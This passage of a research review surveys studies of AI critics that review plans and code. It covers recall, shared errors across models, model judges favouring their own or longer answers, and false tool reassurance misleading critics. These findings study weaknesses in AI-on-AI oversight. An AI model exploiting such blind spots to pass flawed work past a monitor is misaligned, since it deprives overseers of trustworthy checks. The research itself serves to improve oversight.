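A test with known faults measures recall better. In *CR-Bench-v2*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) collected 174 code changes from 11 open-source Python projects. Each change had introduced a fault that somebody later fixed. They tested four models, both when the models reviewed each change once and when they criticised and revised their own reviews. They also tested Google's commercial reviewer, Gemini Code Assist.

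The best reviewers found about a third of the known faults, even after the researchers had used another AI model to discard faults that a reviewer couldn't reasonably infer from the code. The two best caught 46% and 49% of severe faults, but 27% and 26% of medium ones. The strongest model in the test, GPT-5.2, is no longer among the leaders, so current reviewers may find more. Still, a clean review from any of these systems would have been a poor reason to skip other checks.

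A team should measure a critic's recall as well as the quality of its comments. The judges considered 78.0% of Gemini Code Assist's comments useful, but it found only 8.1% of the known faults. A developer who saw only the comments could not tell that it had missed the other 92%.

All four models improved in both recall and usefulness when they revised their own reviews. An earlier version of the benchmark, *CR-Bench* (2026), found that this kind of revision raised recall but added a lot of noise, especially for small models. The newer result is encouraging, but because the two differ, teams should probably test the method on their own code.

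Ratings of usefulness are uncertain. Pereira and colleagues had three AI models rate the comments, and the models largely agreed about which reviewers were better but not about how good they were. Three expert developers rated a sample of 60 comments, and each pair of experts agreed on between 48% and 75% of them.

Zhang and colleagues avoided such ratings by turning human reviewers' comments into automated tests. They gave each AI reviewer's comments to a coding agent, which revised the code, and then ran the tests on the revised version. Together, the AI reviewers solved only about 40% of the tasks. This result measures how well they found and helped to fix problems that people had noticed, so an AI reviewer gets no credit for finding a fault that people missed.

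A critic's measured precision can be far too low if researchers know about only one fault in each text and count every other finding as a false alarm. In *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026), researchers tried to induce a particular false claim in AI-written answers and then had an AI judge look for errors. People examined 25 apparent false alarms, in which the judge had flagged an answer that avoided the claim, and found no genuine ones. In 22 cases the answer contained a different real error, in two the answer key was wrong, and one was unclear.

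### Tests on plans

There is less evidence on plans, and most of it is success rates for whole tasks rather than counts of faults found. A success rate depends on the critic, the planner's revision and the agent that carries out the plan, so it can't be converted into the critic's recall or precision.

Google's Planning Critic is the closest case in actual use. It reviews and refines plans that no person will approve, and in January 2026 Google reported that it reduced task failure rates by 9.5%. Google didn't state the original failure rate or whether the reduction is relative. If 20% of tasks failed before, a relative reduction would leave 18.1% failing, while a reduction of 9.5 percentage points would leave 10.5%. Google also didn't publish a count of false alarms or describe how it made the comparison. Korevec and colleagues gave no measured results when they announced the earlier critic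 in Jules, which reviews finished code.

GitHub tested its critic, Rubber Duck, on a set of difficult programming problems. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with GPT-5.4 as its critic closed 74.7% of the performance gap between Sonnet alone and the stronger Claude Opus 4.6. On problems that involved at least three files and would normally take 70 or more steps, the pair scored 3.8% higher than Sonnet alone. GitHub expects the biggest benefit to come from reviewing plans, but the critic also reviewed code and tests, and the results don't separate the three. GitHub gives no score for GPT-5.4 working alone, so the gain may have come partly from adding a capable model.

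An independent test by Jiang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), *Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments*, isolates plan review better. One model planned tasks that required various software tools, another checked the plan, and a third carried it out. The critic looked for missing steps, steps that the agent couldn't execute, and incorrect dependencies between steps. The planner could revise its plan up to twice. To limit false alarms, the critic approved every plan unless it found a concrete defect. The table shows how many tasks succeeded when the same model carried out all the plans.

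| Planner | No critic | GLM-5.1 as critic | GPT-5.4 as critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 69.9% | 74.5% | 83.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 80.4% | 75.3% | 80.4% |

GPT-5.4 was a better planner than GLM-5.1, and using it as a critic raised the success rate of GLM-5.1's plans by almost 14 percentage points. Using GLM-5.1 to critique GPT-5.4's plans lowered their success rate by about 5 points. GLM-5.1 may have raised false alarms that led GPT-5.4 to spoil good plans, but we can't confirm this from success rates alone.

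Jiang and colleagues conclude that a critic is worth adding only if it could plan better than the planner. That may be slightly too strict, because GLM-5.1 gained 4.6 points from checking its own plans. In a second test on questions about financial documents, adding a critic raised the success rate from 53.3% to 62.7%. Neither test involved a software plan with security, privacy and release requirements. Completing a task also doesn't show that the plan was complete, since an agent can succeed while following a plan that leaves out an access log.

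Sometimes a critic is most useful when it rejects a plan altogether. Felder and colleagues cite a study of 16,991 runs by programming agents in which good plans helped but poor ones led to worse results than having no plan. A very small pilot in *VReAct* (2026) suggests the same. Its critic rejected all five plans it saw, and the system then attempted each question without a plan. Across the whole pilot, only 1 of the 12 runs that followed a plan gave a correct answer, compared with 12 of the 15 that did not. The runs used several different set-ups, so planning may not explain the whole difference. Rejecting every plan worked well with such a bad planner, but with a good one the rejections would all have been false alarms.

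## What makes a critic independent of the plan's author

In the test by Jiang and colleagues, GLM-5.1's plans improved more when GPT-5.4 criticized them than when GLM-5.1 did. This may be because GPT-5.4 is more capable, or because it makes different mistakes from GLM-5.1. If capability explains the gap, a team should use its best model as the critic, even for that model's own plans. If the different mistakes explain it, a critic from another company could help even if it is no better than the planner.

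### Four kinds of independence

A critic can differ from the planner in its context, its model, its evidence or its goal.

| What differs | What this can remove | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Context: the critic starts a new session, without the planner's conversation | Wrong assumptions that built up while the planner worked | Gaps in the model's knowledge |
| Model: another model does the criticism | Mistakes peculiar to one model | Mistakes that many models share, and facts that neither model has |
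| Evidence: the critic reads or tests something the planner did not | Mistakes in the planner's account of the facts | Errors in the new evidence, or in how the critic reads it |
| Goal: the critic's job is to find faults, not to finish the task | Pressure to get the work approved | Ignorance, often with more false alarms |

Suppose the health-app plan has no access log because the planner wrongly concluded, early in a long session, that the app already records every access. A critic in a new session wouldn't start from that conclusion, but it might well accept it if the plan repeated it. So might a critic that used a different model. A critic whose goal is to find faults might question the claim, but only a critic that opened the app's code could settle it.

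### The chance that two reviewers miss the same fault

Let m₁ and m₂ be the shares of faults that two reviewers miss, and let ρ be the correlation between their misses. The share that both miss is:

> m₁·m₂ + ρ·√(m₁(1 − m₁)·m₂(1 − m₂))

The first term is the share that both would miss if their misses were unrelated. The second adds the overlap and is zero when ρ is zero. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) use the same formula in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* for two models that accept the same false claim.

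If each reviewer misses 20% of faults, the formula becomes 0.04 + 0.16ρ. Both reviewers miss the same 4% of faults when their misses are unrelated (ρ = 0), 12% when ρ is 0.5, and 20% when ρ is 1. Of the 20 faults in every 100 that the first reviewer misses, the second therefore catches 16, 8 or none. The formula also works for a planner and its critic, if m₁ is the share of requirements that the planner leaves out.

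A very different critic can still be a bad choice if it misses too many faults. Suppose a team replaced the second reviewer, whose ρ is 0.5, with one whose ρ is 0.2 but which misses half of all faults. The share of faults that both reviewers miss would rise from 12% to 14%.

Two reviewers can also tend to miss the same faults without any common training, because some faults are hard for everyone to find. Changing the model won't remove that part of the correlation.

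### Starting a new session

The easiest way to make a critic more independent is to run the same model again in a new session. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested this on 30 pieces of AI-written work, including code, tutorials and presentation scripts, with five planted errors in each. A review in a new session scored an F1 of 28.6%, against 27.1% for a review in the session that had produced the work, a difference that could easily be chance. A second review in the original session scored only 21.7%, significantly worse than the review in a new session. A new session therefore seems to help mostly when the alternative is a second review in the original one.

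Starting a new session doesn't stop a model from overlooking the same things. In *The Elephant-Goldfish Model for software design review*, Farrag (2026) planted nine defects in each of 47 public design documents. Three of the nine were omissions, each made by deleting a decision the team had agreed on but keeping the part of the design it concerned. A Claude Opus model reviewed each document in three separate new sessions and found 62.4% of the omissions on average.

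If the model's misses in the three sessions had been unrelated, it would have missed about 5% of the 141 omissions, or seven or eight, in all three. It missed 43 in all three. A fourth reading of the same document by the same model would probably have added little.

The average of 62.4% is much higher than the ordinary critics' results on clinical notes in the study by Fox and colleagues. One likely reason is that the deleted decisions often left clues. For example, a design might require the program to log events but no longer mention turning off disk writes during tests. A reader unaware of that decision could still ask how the tests avoid writing to disk.

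### Errors that models share

Using a different model as the critic helps only if it makes different mistakes from the plan's author, and there is good evidence that models often don't. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models' answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions. Among 71 models, when two were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Among a larger set of 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when their companies and designs differed.

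This measure shows how alike two models' errors are when both fail, but not how often both fail, so it is not the ρ in the formula. Similar errors are still a concern for critics, because a critic that would have made the planner's mistake is likely to approve it. Kim and colleagues found this effect when they used one model's answers to grade other models. The grading model gave less accurate models too much credit, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same error.

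Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. They had nine models judge the answers of 39 others without an answer key. The judges rated models that resembled them more favorably, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, to be correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though Llama was right more often on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% versus 41%).

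All these models are now old, but newer ones also share errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared language models with "decision models", which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. Despite this difference in design, when the decision model Jev was confidently wrong, the language models gave the same verdict 96.0% of the time, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors were unrelated. More expensive models made these errors too. Some of the overlap may come from how the models and the human raters used the scales, since most of the models gave lower ratings than people did.

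Gorbett and colleagues measured how much it helps to choose a model from another family. They asked 15 open models from five families whether simple claims were true, and trained small classifiers, called probes, to read each model's judgement from its internal activity. With one type of probe, the correlation between two models' errors was 0.36 within a family and 0.26 across families, but the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower across families (8.9%, compared with 9.8% within a family). With another type of probe, that share was slightly higher across families (8.9%, compared with 8.4%).

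The benefit was so small because, by the formula, correlation accounted for only about half of the shared errors. The rest came from each model's own error rate. Shared errors fell from 13.3% with the models' written answers to 9.1% with probes, almost entirely because the probes were more accurate. Individual pairs of models ranged from 0.5% to 29%. A team would learn more from testing a particular planner and critic together than from checking that different companies made them. However, the claims were much simpler than a software plan, and the researchers had switched off reasoning in the models that offer it.

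Gorbett and colleagues also suggest a check that needs no answer key. They ask each model about a claim and its opposite, then count the cases where both models accept the two contradictory statements. For the health app, a team could ask two critics whether the plan deletes the stored copies when sharing stops, and separately whether any copies remain. If both critics answer yes to both questions, they share an error. But if both wrongly answer that the copies are deleted and that none remain, the check misses their shared error.

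### Do models favour their own work?

A critic might also overrate text that its own model wrote. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, tested eight recent models on 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model answered every question and then ranked all eight answers without being told which model wrote each one. On average, a model placed its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven models placed that same answer. The effect ranged from 0.32 places for the smaller of two Qwen models to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

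Hiding the names evidently doesn't remove the preference. When the researchers revealed them on 200 of the questions, the preference weakened slightly, from 1.24 places to 1.15. The preference probably arises because models tend to write the kind of answer they rate highly. A planner that gives little weight to undoing a release could have the same priorities when it acts as a critic, whether or not it can recognise its own writing.

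A critic that gives its own answers low scores isn't necessarily neutral either. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower on a five-point scale than the other models did, yet ranked them 2.22 places higher. The researchers had not finished comparing the rankings with doctors' judgements, so it is unclear which models ranked the answers most accurately.

Earlier studies probably exaggerated self-preference. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, point out that a judge model that got a question wrong may also be unable to tell which of two answers is right, so it may be guessing when it votes for its own wrong answer. To account for this, they replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and counted how often the judge chose the replacement. Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the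 apparent self-preference exceeded this baseline.

That doesn't mean 90% of the effect in the medical study was an illusion, because the two studies tested different things. Roytburg and colleagues changed the author and kept the same judge, while Ansari and colleagues changed the judge and kept the same answer. The models also differed, with the older experiments using models such as Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. But a critic that can't judge plans well may pass bad work no matter which planner wrote it.

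### Tests of mixed-model critics

Adding a second model usually means adding a second review, so a fair test has to compare reviews by two different models with two reviews by one model. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, made this comparison on the same 30 pieces of work, which Claude Opus 4.6 had written. Two reviews by Claude in new sessions together found 42.7% of the planted errors, while one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7%.

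Much of this gain may come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer. On the pieces where both GPT-5.4 reviews succeeded, they found 52.4% of the errors and the mixed pair found 56.6%, a difference that could be due to chance. The comparison also matched the number of reviews but not the amount of computing each one used.

Song's counts give an estimate of ρ. Claude missed 62.7% of the errors and GPT-5.4 missed 57.3%, so if their misses had been unrelated, they would have missed 36% in common. They actually missed 43% in common, which gives a ρ of about 0.31.

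Using a different model as the critic helped least with missing functionality, the hardest fault for critics to find. Claude found 19% of the planted cases and GPT-5.4 found 21%, even though GPT-5.4 also had the original request. The improvement was larger for factual errors (from 48% to 58%), internal contradictions (37% to 53%) and missing ways to recover from a failure (19% to 34%). A weaker model from another company, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored lower overall than Claude. Critic models from other companies also reported that some real tools and features didn't exist, apparently because they lacked information about them.

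These results need to be replicated. A program matched the findings to an answer key in Korean, but 20 of Claude's 30 reviews in the main comparison were in English, which may have lowered its score. The number of errors Claude found also varied a lot between runs, from 29 to 56.

Another problem is that two models are rarely equally good at a task. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) compares Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 working alone, reviewing their own code, and reviewing each other's. Alone, Claude solved 91.4% of the programming tasks and GPT-5.5 solved 71.6%. If GPT-5.5's code improved after a review by Claude, the reason might be Claude's greater skill at these tasks rather than a difference in outlook.

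In *No Action Without a NOD*, Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) separated more of these factors. Their customer-service agents handled shopping and airline requests, and a critic checked each action that would change something, such as placing an order. The critic could allow the action, send it back or block it. The agents also kept a written record of the customer's goal, the rules and their progress. The table shows average success rates for four Qwen3 models. The critics' averages are calculated from the scores reported in the paper.

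| Arrangement | Shopping | Airline |
|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 41.2% | 35.2% |
| Agent with a written record, no critic | 50.0% | 39.3% |
| The same, with the agent's own model as critic | 48.8% | 39.8% |
| The same, with GPT-5.1 as critic | 53.4% | 43.7% |

A critic running on the agent's own model made almost no difference once the agent kept a record. A GPT-5.1 critic raised success by 3 to 4 points, but GPT-5.1 was both a different model and a much stronger one. The researchers also called GPT-5.1 at the moments when a critic would have sent an action back, but asked it only to update the record. This helped much less than having it send the action back with a judgement, so access to a stronger model was not enough by itself.

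### Critics with their own evidence

Giving a critic different evidence can matter much more than using a different model. Farrag gave the same Opus model both the design document and the conversation in which the team had agreed on its decisions. The model found 94.8% of the omissions, compared with 62.4% when it had only the document. In 140 cases where two reviews of the document alone had missed an omission, a third such review found it 11 times, while a review that included the conversation found it 121 times.

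With the conversation, the reviewer could also catch statements that looked reasonable but contradicted an agreement. In one case, the developer had asked for chat commands to expire after 60 seconds, but the document specified five minutes. The reviewer caught 98.3% of such conflicts with the conversation and almost none without it. The rate without it is low by design, because Farrag had discarded any conflict detectable from the document alone.

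A critic can also inspect the system directly, which improved the recall and precision of OpenAI's code reviewer. *Cross-Provider Review as a Runtime Contract for Coding Agents* (2026) cites a study in which independently checked evidence helped weaker reviewers of code changes, and model size alone did not predict how well a model reviewed.

Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *From Uncertainty to Action*, tested a critic that works in a copy of the agent's environment. They restored the copy to a chosen point in the task, where the critic tested what the agent had done so far and sent a correction only if it found a problem. The critic used the same model as the agent, so its independence came from what it could test. The researchers compared it with self-reflection, advice based on past failures, and a stronger model that writes the next action.

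This critic could still do harm even though it had its own evidence. When the researchers intervened at a random step in runs that would have succeeded, all four kinds of help lowered the average score, by up to 0.14 for one agent and 0.32 for the other on a scale from 0 to 1. The critic's own tests can be wrong or incomplete, and even a correct comment can distract an agent that was doing well.

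Before anything is built, a critic has less to test, but it can still check the plan's assumptions about the existing system. For the health app, it could search the code for existing access logs and run the database change on a copy of the database. It could then start the previous version of the app with that copy to see whether it works without the old columns.

### A different goal and a readiness to object

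Giving a critic a different goal, as OpenAI does with its approval agent, doesn't give the model new knowledge. Farrag also tested Google's Elephant-Goldfish plugin, which sends a document through five stages of review by agents with different roles. All of them used the same Opus model and read only the document. Their final report listed 44.9% of the planted defects, against 50.4% for a single ordinary review, and the process took five times as long. Three ordinary reviews combined found 54.4% in less time than the plugin. The plugin can also use a project's code and a developer's decisions, but this test included neither.

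*Adversarial Review* (2026) also uses a different goal. One agent reviews the code or plan, and a second agent criticises the review. The main agent changes nothing until the two agree or have completed five rounds. In a test on code, this pair scored 5 points higher than a system with four reviewing agents that didn't interact. Two agents that exchange several rounds may use as much computing as four that each work once, so the test doesn't show that the pair uses less.

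Telling a critic to look for faults may only make it object more often. Researchers have to show it both good and bad work to find out whether its judgment has improved. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) did this with ten models that reviewed one another's code. Each model saw 1,090 wrong programs and 1,090 correct ones, paired so that the same author had written both for the same request.

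Seven of the models were lenient, accepting 77% to 95% of the wrong programs. The other three, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 and GPT-5.6, were strict, rejecting 41% to 58% of the correct ones. None was good at telling correct programs from wrong ones, and the share of pairs in which a model judged both programs correctly ranged from only 4% to 19%.

A simple measure of this ability is the share of wrong work a critic rejects minus the share of correct work it rejects. A critic that rejects 15% of wrong plans and 5% of correct ones scores 10 points. A critic that rejects 60% of wrong plans and 50% of correct ones also scores 10, although it would look much better in a test that contained only wrong plans. The best of the ten models scored 15 points. The models might have done better with more information about each request, but switching from a lenient model to a strict one would mainly have replaced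 missed faults with false alarms.

### Whether presentation sways model critics

People tend to trust long, fluent and confident answers too much, and model critics may have a similar weakness. The evidence is strongest for length. In the medical study by Ansari and colleagues, an answer twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher on average, after the researchers accounted for the question, the judge and the author. Longer answers may have been more complete, and completeness was one of the judging criteria. But completeness can't explain a result the researchers cite from Alvarez-Arenas and colleagues, in which some model judges gave long answers high scores even when the answers belonged to unrelated questions.

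Models may also have their own form of fluency. A text has low perplexity when a language model finds its words easy to predict. Ansari and colleagues describe work by Wataoka and colleagues, who found that model judges rated such texts more highly than people did. A model's own writing is usually predictable to it, so this could also explain part of its self-preference.

Evidence on polish and enthusiasm is weaker. In *Can Large Language Models Be Trusted Paper Reviewers?*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o score one research paper five times, then added unsupported praise of its contribution and had it scored five more times. The average rose from 85.8 to 88.4 out of 100, but two of the five later scores were 85, matching the lowest earlier score. The test also used only one paper and an old model, so it can't show much.

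Reassuring reports from other tools are a more serious concern, because many critics routinely receive them. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) tested how models use notes from a program that analyses code for security faults. Such programs can miss real faults or report ones that don't exist. The models judged vulnerable functions and their repaired versions, sometimes with a false note that a missing safety check was present or that an existing one was missing.

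False reassurance lowered the detection of real faults by up to 19 percentage points, compared with true notes about the same operations. False alarms never significantly lowered accuracy, and the model often looked for the check and found it. Unlike an alarm, which gives a critic something to look for, a reassurance suggests that there is no need to look. A critic reviewing the health-app plan could miss a fault this way if an automated scan wrongly reported that access to results was "fully controlled".

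True notes raised accuracy by only 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. Instructions to treat the tool's statements with caution didn't reliably help either. The best one worked in the first tests but failed on new data. It worked better to have the model check each statement against the code in a separate call, then show it the statements that had failed. This raised accuracy under false reassurance by 12 points for one model. The gain for a second model was half as large and could have been chance.

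Liu and Gao cite a study by Shahriar and colleagues in which the author's name, the wording of the task and earlier verdicts affected all eight models tested. These details mainly changed how often the models flagged code, not how well they distinguished safe code from vulnerable code. The false notes had a different effect. Reassurances moved the verdicts further than alarms did, whereas both should have moved them by similar amounts if the notes had only made the models more or less cautious.

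Liu and Gao mention a test by Thornton in which misleading code comments had no significant effect on leading models, although the test used only 100 samples. In the study by Ansari and colleagues, the order of the answers did not explain the models' preference for their own.

None of these experiments gave a model critic the same faulty plan in a polished version and a clumsy one. That would be the most direct test of whether polish hides omissions from critics. The test would also need complete plans in both styles, to show whether the critic had become less accurate or only more lenient.

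### Withholding the planner's explanation

If reassuring statements can mislead a critic, it seems sensible to hide the planner's explanation of its own work from the critic. Song describes an earlier pilot in which several agents reviewed work in sequence. The later agents could see the earlier ones' conclusions and did nothing but agree with them. A critic that reads "all privacy requirements are covered" before it reads the plan could also simply agree.

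Without the conversation, however, Farrag's reviewer missed about a third more of the omissions and nearly every conflict with an agreement. Having the conversation did not measurably reduce its ability to find defects visible in the document. It found 87.5% of them with the conversation and 88.4% without it. But an AI model had written these conversations for the experiment in a separate session, and they stated each decision clearly. A real session may include decisions that the owner later reversed, or long arguments for a bad choice, and these could mislead the reviewer more.

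Song found that withholding the original request barely changed GPT-5.4's F1, which went from 32.3% to 32.1%. Two weaker models' scores rose by 2 to 3 points, though Song did not test whether these gains were more than chance. This probably conflicts less with Farrag's result than it seems, because a reviewer can recognise a factual error or a contradiction without the request. It does need the request to notice that a plan has links expire after thirty days when the owner asked for seven.

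The critic needs the owner's decisions, preferably in the owner's own words, because they determine what the plan should contain. It doesn't need the planner's arguments that the plan meets them. Farrag suggests that a short record of decisions might replace the full conversation, but nobody has yet tested whether such a record stays accurate as requirements change.

Some of the planner's reasons are useful too. A critic might object to the copies that the health app stores "for speed", but the objection would be weaker if the planner had measured that results take twenty seconds to open without them. The critic could write down its findings before reading the planner's reasons. It should then withdraw a finding only if the planner cites evidence the critic can check, such as the record of those loading times.

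## What revision after criticism improves and what it can damage

A critic's findings improve a plan only if the planner acts on them well. A revision can fix one fault and create another, or damage a sound part of the plan that the critic mistakenly faulted. A team therefore needs rules for checking each new version and for deciding when to stop revising.

### A loop with three outcomes

The manufacturing critic in *Physics-Grounded Multi-Agent Architecture*, which can accept, revise or escalate, provides a useful pattern for such a loop. Adapted to plans, its procedure looks like this:

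1. Set a limit on the number of reviews, and keep every version of the plan.
2. Have the critic check the whole plan against every requirement and look for wrong statements.
3. If every check passes, accept the plan and send it to the approver.
4. If a failed check depends on a decision that only a person can make, or the critic has used its last review, escalate. Give the person the plan, the failed checks and the question that needs an answer.
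5. Otherwise, return the findings to the planner, which revises the plan. Go back to step 2.

The manufacturing critic checks whether the answer fits the question, whether every number comes from a calculation tool, whether every claimed rule has a source, and whether the proposed adjustment is within safe physical limits. It escalates when its reviews run out, because otherwise a bad answer could get through after enough failed reviews. A person can overrule the critic, and the system records the override.

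Step 2 covers the whole plan because a revision can break a requirement that the plan met before. Checking only whether the planner dealt with the critic's last findings would miss the newly broken requirement.

The researchers tested their critic with six open models and 75 questions. They removed about 30% of the hints that told the system which analysis tools a question needed, then ran every question with and without the critic. The average F1 for choosing the right tools was 0.67 with the critic and 0.29 without it. With the critic, the system recovered every missing tool in 61% of the runs where hints had been removed. But the runs without a critic had no second attempt, so some of the improvement may come from trying again rather than from the criticism.

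### Two revisions of the health-app plan

Suppose the health-app plan goes through this loop. The table shows what the critic finds at each review.

| Review | What the planner has just changed | Checks that fail | Requirements met |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing (first draft) | Link expiry, access log, deletion, undoing the database change | 8 of 12 |
| 2 | Adds a 30-day limit on links, a step that deletes the stored copies, a backup of the old columns with a script to restore them, and a log of the doctor's name, the time and the result shown | Deletion, encryption | 10 of 12 |
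| 3 | Encrypts the log and deletes its entries when the patient stops sharing | Access log | 11 of 12 |

In the first revision, the planner copied each result into the log so that the patient could see exactly what the doctor had read. The log therefore also stores health data, but it isn't encrypted, so the plan fails a requirement that the first draft met. The log also keeps the results after the patient stops sharing. The second revision solves both problems, but a patient who stops sharing because they suspect misuse can no longer find out who opened the result.

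A critic that rechecked only its four original findings might have accepted the plan at the second review, because the plan now had an expiry date, a log, a deletion step and a restore script. The plan also met a growing number of requirements, which would have looked like steady progress.

A better log would record a reference number in place of the result and keep its entries after sharing stops. Even those entries can be sensitive, since a record that a cancer specialist opened a result suggests something about the patient's health. The owner's requirements don't cover how long to keep the entries or who may read them, so the critic should escalate both questions even if it has reviews left.

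### Self-critique on planning puzzles

Puzzles are useful for testing revision loops because a program can check whether each change made the answer right or wrong. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, had GPT-4 solve four kinds of puzzle and criticise its own solutions for up to 15 rounds. In Blocksworld, the model plans how to move blocks into a given arrangement. Mystery Blocksworld is the same puzzle with the actions renamed so their names no longer help. In graph colouring, the model must colour the points of a network so that no two connected points have the same colour, and in the Game of 24 it must combine four numbers to make 24.

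| Puzzle | One attempt | GPT-4 criticises itself | A program names the first error | No criticism, up to 15 attempts, a program picks a correct one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 38% | 28% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 37% | 40% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 87% | 68% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 8% | 9% |

Self-critique improved GPT-4's results on Blocksworld but worsened them on the other three puzzles. Much of the decline came from the critic rejecting correct answers, which GPT-4 then replaced with worse ones.

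The loop did much better when a program checked the answers. But on graph colouring and Mystery Blocksworld, GPT-4 did just as well when it tried again without any feedback until the program accepted an answer. Stechly and colleagues conclude that the content of the feedback made little difference, but their Blocksworld results suggest otherwise. Success there was 60% when the program reported only that the plan was wrong and 87% when it reported the first error.

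Nearly two years later, Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, reported large gains from self-critique. On Blocksworld, it raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's success rate from 49.8% to 85.5%, and to 89.3% when five critiques voted on each plan. With a program that always judged plans correctly, the rate would have been 91.5%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved from 68.0% to 89.5% and GPT-4o from 42.8% to 64.2%. The much smaller Gemma 2 did not improve there.

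The two papers conflict less than their conclusions suggest. In both, self-critique helped on Blocksworld, and Bohnet and colleagues did not test graph colouring or the Game of 24. The results do conflict on Mystery Blocksworld, where Gemini's success rose from 22.3% to 35.2%. Gemini was newer than GPT-4, was given solved examples before planning, and worked in a formal planning language, whereas GPT-4 worked in English.

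The instructions to the critic also mattered a great deal. Bohnet and colleagues removed parts of them in turn and tested each version on 1,000 Blocksworld problems:

| Instructions to the critic | First attempt | After up to ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| The puzzle's rules, a three-step method for checking an action, and an order to verify every action | 55.7% | 79.5% |
| The same without the rules | 56.0% | 74.4% |
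| Only the order to verify every action | 55.2% | 64.0% |
| A general request to verify the plan step by step | 56.1% | 57.5% |

The three-step method told the critic to look up what an action requires, check that those conditions hold, and write down the resulting situation. Self-critique added 24 points with these instructions and hardly anything with a general request. Critics of clinical notes also did much better when they gave a separate verdict on each fact. The critics that Bohnet and colleagues tested rarely rejected a correct plan, so a good first attempt normally survived. Their usual mistake was to accept a wrong one.

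Both papers tested models that are now old, and later evidence is less favourable to self-critique. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) compared revision by models and by people, and found that a model asked to revise without new information behaves much as if it were writing a new answer. In *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, agents with a critic or a memory of earlier failures did no better than an ordinary agent. That test was strict, because a single impossible action ended the attempt.

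A puzzle's rules also state everything a correct plan must satisfy. Success on puzzles is therefore weak evidence that self-critique would find something nobody had listed, such as an access log.

### A formal checker as critic

In *Framing Goal-Directed Reasoning with Critique-Centric Refinement for LLM-Symbolic Planning* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), all the criticism comes from a program that simulates the plan. If the plan fails, the program reports one of three causes: a step needs something that no other step provides, the step that provides it comes too late, or another step undoes it before it is needed. The health-app migration has the third fault if it removes the old columns while some users still run the previous version of the app.

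Liu and colleagues trained one copy of a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, to write plans and another to revise them. On 480 problems, 81.7% of the first drafts succeeded. Three rounds of revision raised this to 85.2%, then 88.3%, then 90.8%. Without this training, the same model solved 32.9% of the problems when it reasoned step by step and 34.8% when it also refined its own answers. The rise from 81.7% to 90.8% comes from the revisions, but the gap between 34.8% and 90.8% also reflects the training.

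The model improved more over the three rounds when it changed only the faulty steps (9.2 points) than when it rewrote the whole plan (6.7) or both the plan and the reasoning behind it (7.3). Rewriting gained more in the first round but then levelled off. For the health app, this suggests asking the planner to change only the steps that a finding concerns, and having the critic recheck everything.

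A program can't check a whole software plan in this way, because nobody has formally defined what a clear consent screen is. But a short program could check the order of the release steps if a team listed which database columns each version of the app needs and which columns each step adds or removes.

### Audits and repairs on real programs

*A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (Shafique, Miller and Heymann, 2026) gives the fullest account of a revision loop on realistic work. In the study, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote new versions of ten standard Linux programs from their manuals alone, including grep, which searches text; less, which displays it; and make, which builds other software.

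A critic first reviewed each design against the manual and a checklist of features. Once the program was coded, a separate agent in a new session audited it and accepted it, sent it back, or escalated an ambiguity to a person. Another agent then looked for security faults. After every security repair, the program had to pass the first audit again before the next security audit. The cycle ended when no serious or medium faults remained, or after 20 security audits.

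Shafique and colleagues then tested the finished programs by fuzzing, feeding each program large amounts of random or mutated input to see whether it crashed or hung. They had barred the auditing agents from fuzzing so that the final test would be independent of the audits. The new programs had 5 distinct failures, and the established human-written versions had 19. Three of the 5 came from outside code libraries that the human-written versions also used. The other two were a calculation so large that it practically never finished and an inefficient algorithm in a program that indexes text.

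This is a good result, but fuzzing detects crashes and hangs, not missing features. Some of the new programs avoided a crash because they had fewer features. The new file-transfer program, for example, avoided a library fault by never enabling international text, and it silently discards accented characters that the original accepts. The researchers also didn't fuzz the programs before the audits, so nobody knows how many failures the audits prevented.

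The worst omissions were in `make`. It passed all the agents' tests and went through more than 20 rounds of the first audit, yet it could still build little beyond a simple program. The researchers discovered this by trying to build the Linux kernel and 17 other software packages with it. Adding the missing features took about another week.

The tests and audits had missed these gaps partly because the agents based both the tests and the program on the same manual. Building real software introduced requirements that the agents had not taken from the manual. A health-app team could similarly give a trial version to a few doctors and patients and watch where they get stuck.

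### Faults that repairs introduce

Repairs to the Linux programs often broke something that had worked. The existing tests usually exposed the damage, and the agents fixed it in a later round. A 2026 model therefore still breaks working parts when it makes repairs, though repeated checks can limit the damage.

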